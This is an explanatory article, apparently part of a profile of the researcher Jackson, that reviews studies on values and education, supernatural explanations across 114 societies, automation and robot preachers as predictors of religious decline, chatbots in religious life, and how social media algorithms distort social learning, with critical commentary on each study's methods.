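Education may matter more than income. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, analysed World Values Survey data on 268,992 people in 95 countries from 2005 to 2022. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In 70 per cent of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to those of the United States, but income and social status showed no such pattern, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). This supports Jackson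 and Medvedev's doubts about wealth but makes divergence harder to explain. Gaps in schooling between rich and poor countries have narrowed, which should have brought values closer together if schooling makes people more Western. Perhaps Western populations changed faster than schools could spread their values, or people with Western values are more likely to stay in education.

Jackson and Medvedev have continued to compare countries. In November 2025, Jackson shared a post on Bluesky thanking him and Medvedev for a talk on how attitudes toward the rich vary around the world. The post does not include any results.

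### Supernatural explanations in 114 societies

Surveys cannot show what people believed in societies that have since disappeared or changed greatly, so researchers rely on ethnographies, which are written descriptions of how a people lives. In a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jackson, Kurt Gray and four colleagues used ethnographies from the eighteenth to the twentieth century to study 114 non-industrial societies, ranging from the ǃKung hunter-gatherers of southern Africa to the Javanese and the Turks.

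The researchers wanted to refine the old idea of the "god of the gaps", which holds that people use religion to explain what they cannot otherwise understand, but does not specify which gaps religion fills. They chose three natural events (infectious disease, natural hazards such as earthquakes, and food scarcity with natural causes) and three social ones (war, murder and theft), as The Psychologist reports. They read the texts for each society and recorded whether supernatural explanations of each event were absent, uncommon or common, according to Discover's *Why We Believe That the Supernatural Causes Natural Events*.

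The records contained supernatural explanations for both natural and social events. The Cayapa of Ecuador attributed lightning to the glinting sword of a Thunder spirit, and the Comanche explained the timing of war through medicine men's dreams. But explanations of natural events were more widespread. *God of the Gaps*, the researchers' own account in Behavioral Scientist, reports that 96 per cent of societies had a supernatural explanation for disease, 92 per cent for food scarcity and 90 per cent for natural hazards. For social events, 82 per cent had one for murder, 67 per cent for war and 26 per cent for theft.

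Theft accounts for much of the contrast between natural and social events. The three natural events average 93 per cent and the three social ones 58 per cent, but without theft the social average is about 75 per cent. Supernatural explanations of murder were nearly as common as those of natural hazards. Each category has only three events, so a different choice of events could have changed the gap considerably.

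The authors favor the explanation that people look for somebody responsible. A thief or an enemy army is an obvious culprit, but an earthquake has none, so people supply a god or spirit. *All Models Are Wrong, and Some Are Religious* (2022) instead attributes supernatural explanations to mental abilities that evolved for explaining complex things, not to a misfiring tendency to see agents everywhere. The percentages are consistent with both theories, since an earthquake is hard to explain and also lacks an obvious culprit.

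Belief in witchcraft makes it harder to separate natural events from social ones. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, note that people in many small-scale societies blame death and other misfortunes on the hidden malice of others. If villagers blame a fatal illness on a neighbour's sorcery, a researcher may record a supernatural explanation of disease, a natural event, even though the villagers see the death as murder, a social one.

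In *Supernatural beliefs have featured in every society throughout history*, Jackson and Bastian (2023) write that supernatural explanations of social events were more common in larger and more complex societies, meaning more populous ones with currency and land transport. People in such societies may know and trust each other less, and so suspect witchcraft more readily. They may also worry more about war and theft, or have more religious professionals offering protection for a fee. Crimes may also go unsolved more often in a large society, and people could then attribute them to spirits.

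Planer and Sterelny describe occult accusations in small societies, where people know each other well, which complicates the argument from distrust. Natural explanations also had less room to increase with complexity, because nearly every society already had them. Jackson and Bastian write that societies develop more supernatural explanations of social events as they grow, but the study compared different societies rather than following the same ones through time. Showing that growth changed what people used the supernatural to explain would require historical records of individual societies before and after they grew.

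## What has he found about robots, AI and religion?

In 2023 Jackson published two papers that link automation with weaker religion. In the first, robots and AI seem so powerful that people feel less need for gods. In the second, robots make poor preachers because people doubt that a machine can believe or feel anything.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) begins with the practical uses of religion. Shamans in many folk religions use divination to forecast the weather or choose a cure, and Christians pray more when they are ill or short of money. If machines can forecast the weather, diagnose illness and make what people need, people may bring fewer of these problems to a god or a priest.

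Earlier technology also solved practical problems, yet religion survived the industrial revolution, and most scholars of religion have given up Max Weber's prediction that science would "disenchant" the world. Jackson and colleagues replied that people see AI differently from older technology, and cited research in which people associated robots and AI with gods more than with humans. They also surveyed 76 business executives at a day-long seminar on AI and found them more inclined afterwards to think that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature.

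The hypothesis resembles Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart's existential security theory, which also predicts that religion will decline as life gets easier. In their theory, wealth and stability remove the fears that make religion attractive. Jackson's hypothesis depends more on what people think technology can do for them, so it predicts that religion will decline faster where there is more automation, even among equally rich countries.

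### Countries and cities

In the first of five studies, the researchers compared the number of industrial robots in 68 countries from 2006 to 2019 with about two million people's answers to a Gallup question about whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. Religiosity fell by about 3 per cent per decade where robots were common (one standard deviation above the average) but hardly changed where they were rare (one standard deviation below).

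Mobile phones and access to electricity did not predict religious decline, so technology in general does not seem to explain the result. Attitudes to individual choice, on matters such as divorce and abortion, did not predict decline either, although countries with more permissive attitudes were much less religious overall.

Wealth is the obvious alternative explanation. The main models controlled for GDP per person, but they did not account for the possibility, predicted by existential security theory, that religiosity changes at different rates in rich and poor countries. Jackson and colleagues report that the result held when they accounted for this. The main models also did not control for schooling or the age of the population, either of which could differ between countries with many robots and countries with few.

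The second study compared 110 metropolitan areas in the United States, using answers from over a million people between 2008 and 2016. This was a stricter test than comparing countries, because American cities are more alike. Religiosity fell by about 3 per cent per decade where the number of robots had grown quickly, and showed no reliable change where it had grown slowly. Income, population and residential mobility did not explain the difference. The researchers could not test whether unemployment did, because the model failed when they let the trend vary with it, and this is a serious gap because the period began in a recession.

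The city data show percentage growth in robots between 2010 and 2015, which ranged from 1.75 per cent in Shreveport, Louisiana, to 33.5 per cent in Charleston, West Virginia. A city with few robots can have a high growth rate, so the rate is only a loose measure of how much automation residents encounter.

Industrial robots are also an odd test of the theory. Few people work beside one, and Jackson and colleagues expect automation that resembles an assembly line to have less effect on people's view of what technology can achieve. They point out that countries with large robotics industries also use more AI. The robot counts may therefore be a proxy for AI use, but they could equally be a proxy for something else about advanced manufacturing economies.

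### Workers in New Zealand and Indonesia

Trends across countries need not hold for individuals, so the third study used a survey that followed New Zealanders from 2009 to 2020. Of the 69,021 people who took part at least once, 46,680 reported on their religion more than once. The survey did not measure contact with AI, so the researchers looked up each person's occupation in O\*NET, a large occupational database, and used its rating of how important programming was to the job.

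This proxy picks out software engineers and web developers, many of whom probably did little work with AI in those years. The researchers controlled for the importance of biology, chemistry, mathematics and medicine, which makes it less likely that scientific training in general explains the result, but these controls cannot separate work with AI from other programming.

People whose jobs scored one standard deviation above the average had 0.55 times the odds of believing in God. Odds are the probability of belief divided by the probability of disbelief:

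odds = p / (1 − p)

If half the people in average jobs believe, their odds of believing are 1. An odds ratio of 0.55 lowers the odds to 0.55, a probability of 0.55 / 1.55, or about 35.5 per cent. The probability is therefore only 29 per cent lower, although the odds are 45 per cent lower. The paper describes these people as 45 per cent less likely to believe, and Chicago Booth Review's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* repeats the phrase, which most readers will take to mean probability.

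Atheists may be more likely to become programmers. To account for this, the researchers tested whether belief changed when the same person's exposure changed, using 5,542 people who had answered at least six times. Belief did change, but the odds ratio was only 0.98. If exposure was on the same scale as before, someone with a 50 per cent chance of believing would drop to about 49.5 per cent. Most of the difference between programmers and other people therefore seems to come from who becomes a programmer.

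The researchers also found that a person's exposure two survey waves earlier predicted disbelief better than current exposure did. They suggest that working with AI could weaken belief even after someone leaves the job. But a past job is also a clue to a person's education and temperament, so the delay does not rule out selection into these jobs.

In the fourth study, the researchers surveyed 238 employees, most of them Muslim, at an Indonesian food manufacturer that was introducing AI. In the first week, employees reported how often they had interacted with AI and answered questions about their religious commitment. A week later, they rated how important religion had been to them recently and how often they had prayed, read scripture or attended services. Employees who had interacted with AI more often tended to be less religious in the second survey (a correlation of −0.24). A weaker link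 remained after the researchers controlled for religious commitment in the first survey.

They interpret this as a decline in religiosity. However, the two surveys used different religious scales, so a difference that the first scale missed could produce the same result without anyone becoming less religious.

### An experiment on religious conviction

The fifth study was an experiment, so selection is much less of a problem. The researchers randomly assigned 1,371 people (the paper rounds this to 1,400) to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences. One group read about ChatGPT, AI-generated X-rays and internet-connected farming. The other read about how the brain produces sign language, a link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis.

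Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether each text strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. Ratings were 0.71 points lower in the AI group. The gap was 1.05 points among religious people and a statistically insignificant 0.19 points among the rest. Participants also associated AI less with discovering or applying laws of nature, and in a statistical model this accounted for the whole difference in conviction.

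Participants judged how the reading had affected their own faith; their conviction was not measured before and after. Both questions covered only a strengthening of faith, so a believer might give a low rating either because AI had shaken their faith or because the text had no effect on it. Perhaps reading about photosynthesis brought believers closer to God and reading about ChatGPT had no effect.

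The choice of texts makes this more plausible. The science texts were about brains, skin and plants, while the AI texts were about manufactured things. People who see God's work in nature might well prefer a text about photosynthesis to one about any machine. A third group reading about technology without AI, such as a new bridge, would have helped to separate reactions to AI from reactions to manufactured things in general.

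The paper's supplementary studies also raise the possibility of reverse causation. Religious people, both around the world and within the United States, viewed automation less favourably than non-religious people did, even after controls for their attitudes to science. Less religious places and workers may therefore have adopted automation more readily. Another supplementary study suggested a mechanism that would not require anyone to see AI as superhuman. Participants thought that AI jobs focused on "how" questions rather than "why" questions and were less likely to inspire devotion.

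### Robot preachers

Jackson's work on preachers draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory of social learning, which proposes that people learn more readily from others whose actions support what they profess. A credibility-enhancing display is an act that would disadvantage someone who did not hold the belief. In Henrich's example, eating a blue mushroom gives others good reason to think it is safe. Priestly celibacy may work similarly.

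Surveys had shown that people who saw more of these displays in childhood were more likely to be religious as adults. But devout parents may also put more pressure on their children to believe, so it is hard to isolate the effect of credibility. Robots let researchers change the preacher while keeping the doctrine the same.

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues expected robots to be less credible because people perceive them as having less of a mind than humans, with less agency (thought and action) and less patiency (feeling). A machine without beliefs cannot be sincere, and it makes no sacrifice by being celibate.

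Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar, modelled on the deity of mercy, gives sermons. The researchers surveyed visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. They analysed responses from 398 people, after excluding 24 who had come specifically to see the robot. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could donate any of it to the temple.

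Of those who heard Mindar, 68 per cent donated something, compared with 80 per cent of those who heard a human. The two groups did not differ reliably in the share who gave the full amount. Visitors also rated the robot as less credible. The gap in donations was largest among people who thought highly of human preachers.

The audiences already differed in religious belief, with 39 per cent of Mindar's believing in God against 62 per cent of the human preacher's. The gap in donations remained after controls for religious belief and earlier donations, but the paper's figures for earlier donations conflict. It reports that 64 per cent of all visitors had already donated, but only 26 per cent of Mindar's audience and 44 per cent of the human preacher's.

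The sermons differed as well. Mindar always delivered the same 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra, with audiovisual effects, while the human preachers varied theirs and used no effects. Visitors may have given less because they disliked the sermon or felt they had watched a show, and statistical controls for belief cannot rule out either explanation.

The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed that problem. A robot or a human delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*, and the researchers assigned the preachers to days at random. The 239 visitors could donate any of the five Singapore dollars they received for taking part. The results imply that people who heard the robot gave about 27 per cent less. They were also less willing to hand out flyers and slightly less inclined to share the sermon's message.

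This is better evidence than the Kyoto study, but the statistics probably overstate its precision. The researchers had at most about 14 days to assign over the two-week study, but they analysed the visitors as if each had been assigned separately. Anything unusual about a few days could have affected many visitors at once.

For the third study, Jackson wrote a sermon and the researchers showed it to 274 American Christians online, telling some that AI had generated it and others that a preacher had written it. Those told it was by AI expected to feel less religious commitment if they heard it at their own church, averaging 5.41 out of 10 compared with 6.41 for the other group. The differences were much larger for ratings of the author's mind (3.28 compared with 8.57) and of credibility (4.40 compared with 7.55).

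Here only the supposed author of the text changed, so the label must have caused the difference. But participants were imagining a service, and might react differently at a real one.

The evidence that robots lower commitment is more convincing than the explanation for it. The researchers measured credibility and mind perception but did not vary them separately. Their credibility scale also asked whether the preacher believed the sermon, and anyone who thinks machines have no beliefs will give a low answer. In the online study, likability also explained part of the effect. Ratings of agency (thinking) and patiency (feeling) were so closely correlated (0.87) that the researchers could not tell which matters more.

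### Religion since the spread of chatbots

These data mostly predate the widespread use of chatbots. The national robot figures end in 2019 and the New Zealand survey in 2020, and Jackson and colleagues ran the online sermon experiment before ChatGPT was released. Neither paper appears to have been directly replicated.

Chatbots now play a much larger role in religious life than robots like Mindar ever did. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026), OpenAI reports more than 70 million requests about religion each week, though some could be homework questions. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) describes businesses, such as GitaGPT, that offer existential advice. Houses of worship also use AI-written sermons, and Boston University reports that some believers worry about clergy presenting a machine's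 work as their own. Jackson's online experiment suggests that such sermons would lower commitment mainly when the congregation knows or suspects that AI wrote them.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence against a simple conflict between AI and religion. In two preregistered surveys of 695 Americans in total, people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). They tended to seek moral advice from many other sources too, which explained most of the link. The surveys used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", for prayer, chatbots and other advice, so a tendency to choose high answers may have inflated the correlations. But people's ratings of their own religiousness, which used a different scale, also predicted use of chatbots for moral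 advice (0.21 and 0.27).

Zheng and colleagues see chatbots as adding to religious guidance rather than replacing it. If they are right, the argument that AI makes religion less useful is weaker, at least for moral advice. Their results also cast some doubt on Jackson and colleagues' suggestion that religion might survive as a source of morality because people dislike machines making moral decisions. But the surveys compared different people at one time, so they cannot show whether someone who uses a chatbot for years becomes more or less religious.

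Other studies find that religious people are warier of AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) links greater religiosity with more negative attitudes to AI among 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans. But one experiment summarised in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI. These results do not necessarily conflict, because people can be anxious about a technology and still use it.

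Interviews and online discussions suggest that many users give chatbots only a limited role. One Hindu participant in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) valued being able to ask AI religious questions without social judgement. Another used AI to relate scripture to everyday life but did not treat AI as a final authority. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), participants felt that self-reflection was less valuable when AI did it for them. Users quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) worried that chatbots repeat people's beliefs back to them and lack the authority of lived faith.

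These doubts fit the theory behind the robot preacher studies, and a larger survey gives that theory some indirect support. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,000 people about AI in six occupations, including religious work. People's fears depended on the mismatch between the traits they thought a job required and those they thought AI could have. The survey measured fear rather than commitment, and it is not wholly independent of Jackson's work, since Azim Shariff co-authored both.

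Jackson told Chicago Booth Review that earlier research does not support a strong "disenchantment" effect from science in general. He has also suggested there that automation may increase religious polarisation. That would make sense if automation stayed concentrated in countries already losing religion. But chatbots can spread quickly in religious countries with few industrial robots, because they don't need factories. If his hypothesis is right, religion should weaken there too, and the polarisation could eventually reverse.

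### Algorithms and social learning

A robot preacher gives people a less credible model to learn from. Social media algorithms also affect learning, by changing which people and ideas users see. *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical article that Jackson co-wrote, argues that people are biased towards prestigious, ingroup-related, moral or emotional ("PRIME") information. These biases often help people learn from successful members of their group and maintain cooperation.

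Algorithms designed to hold users' attention exploit the same biases and show people more of this material. The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other research shows* calls the result "functional misalignment", because social learning supports cooperation while the algorithm promotes engagement. The article explains that prestige, for instance, becomes a worse guide to success when people can fake it online. Users may also come to think that hostile opinions are more common than they are.

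Later experiments support much of this argument. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants, in which engagement-based feeds showed more ingroup, moral and emotional political content. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, which predicted their intentions to post more of it. The feeds were simulated, so the effects on real platforms could be larger or smaller.

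Brady and colleagues proposed that platforms diversify feeds within limits and tell users more about why they see particular posts. Brady argued in Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023) that such changes need not reduce engagement. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes a redesigned feed that reduced divisive content and that users enjoyed more. But in the four preregistered studies, an algorithm designed to bridge political groups made participants underestimate how common some of this content was.

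Jackson does not appear to have stated a public view on AI risk, alignment or the regulation of AI.
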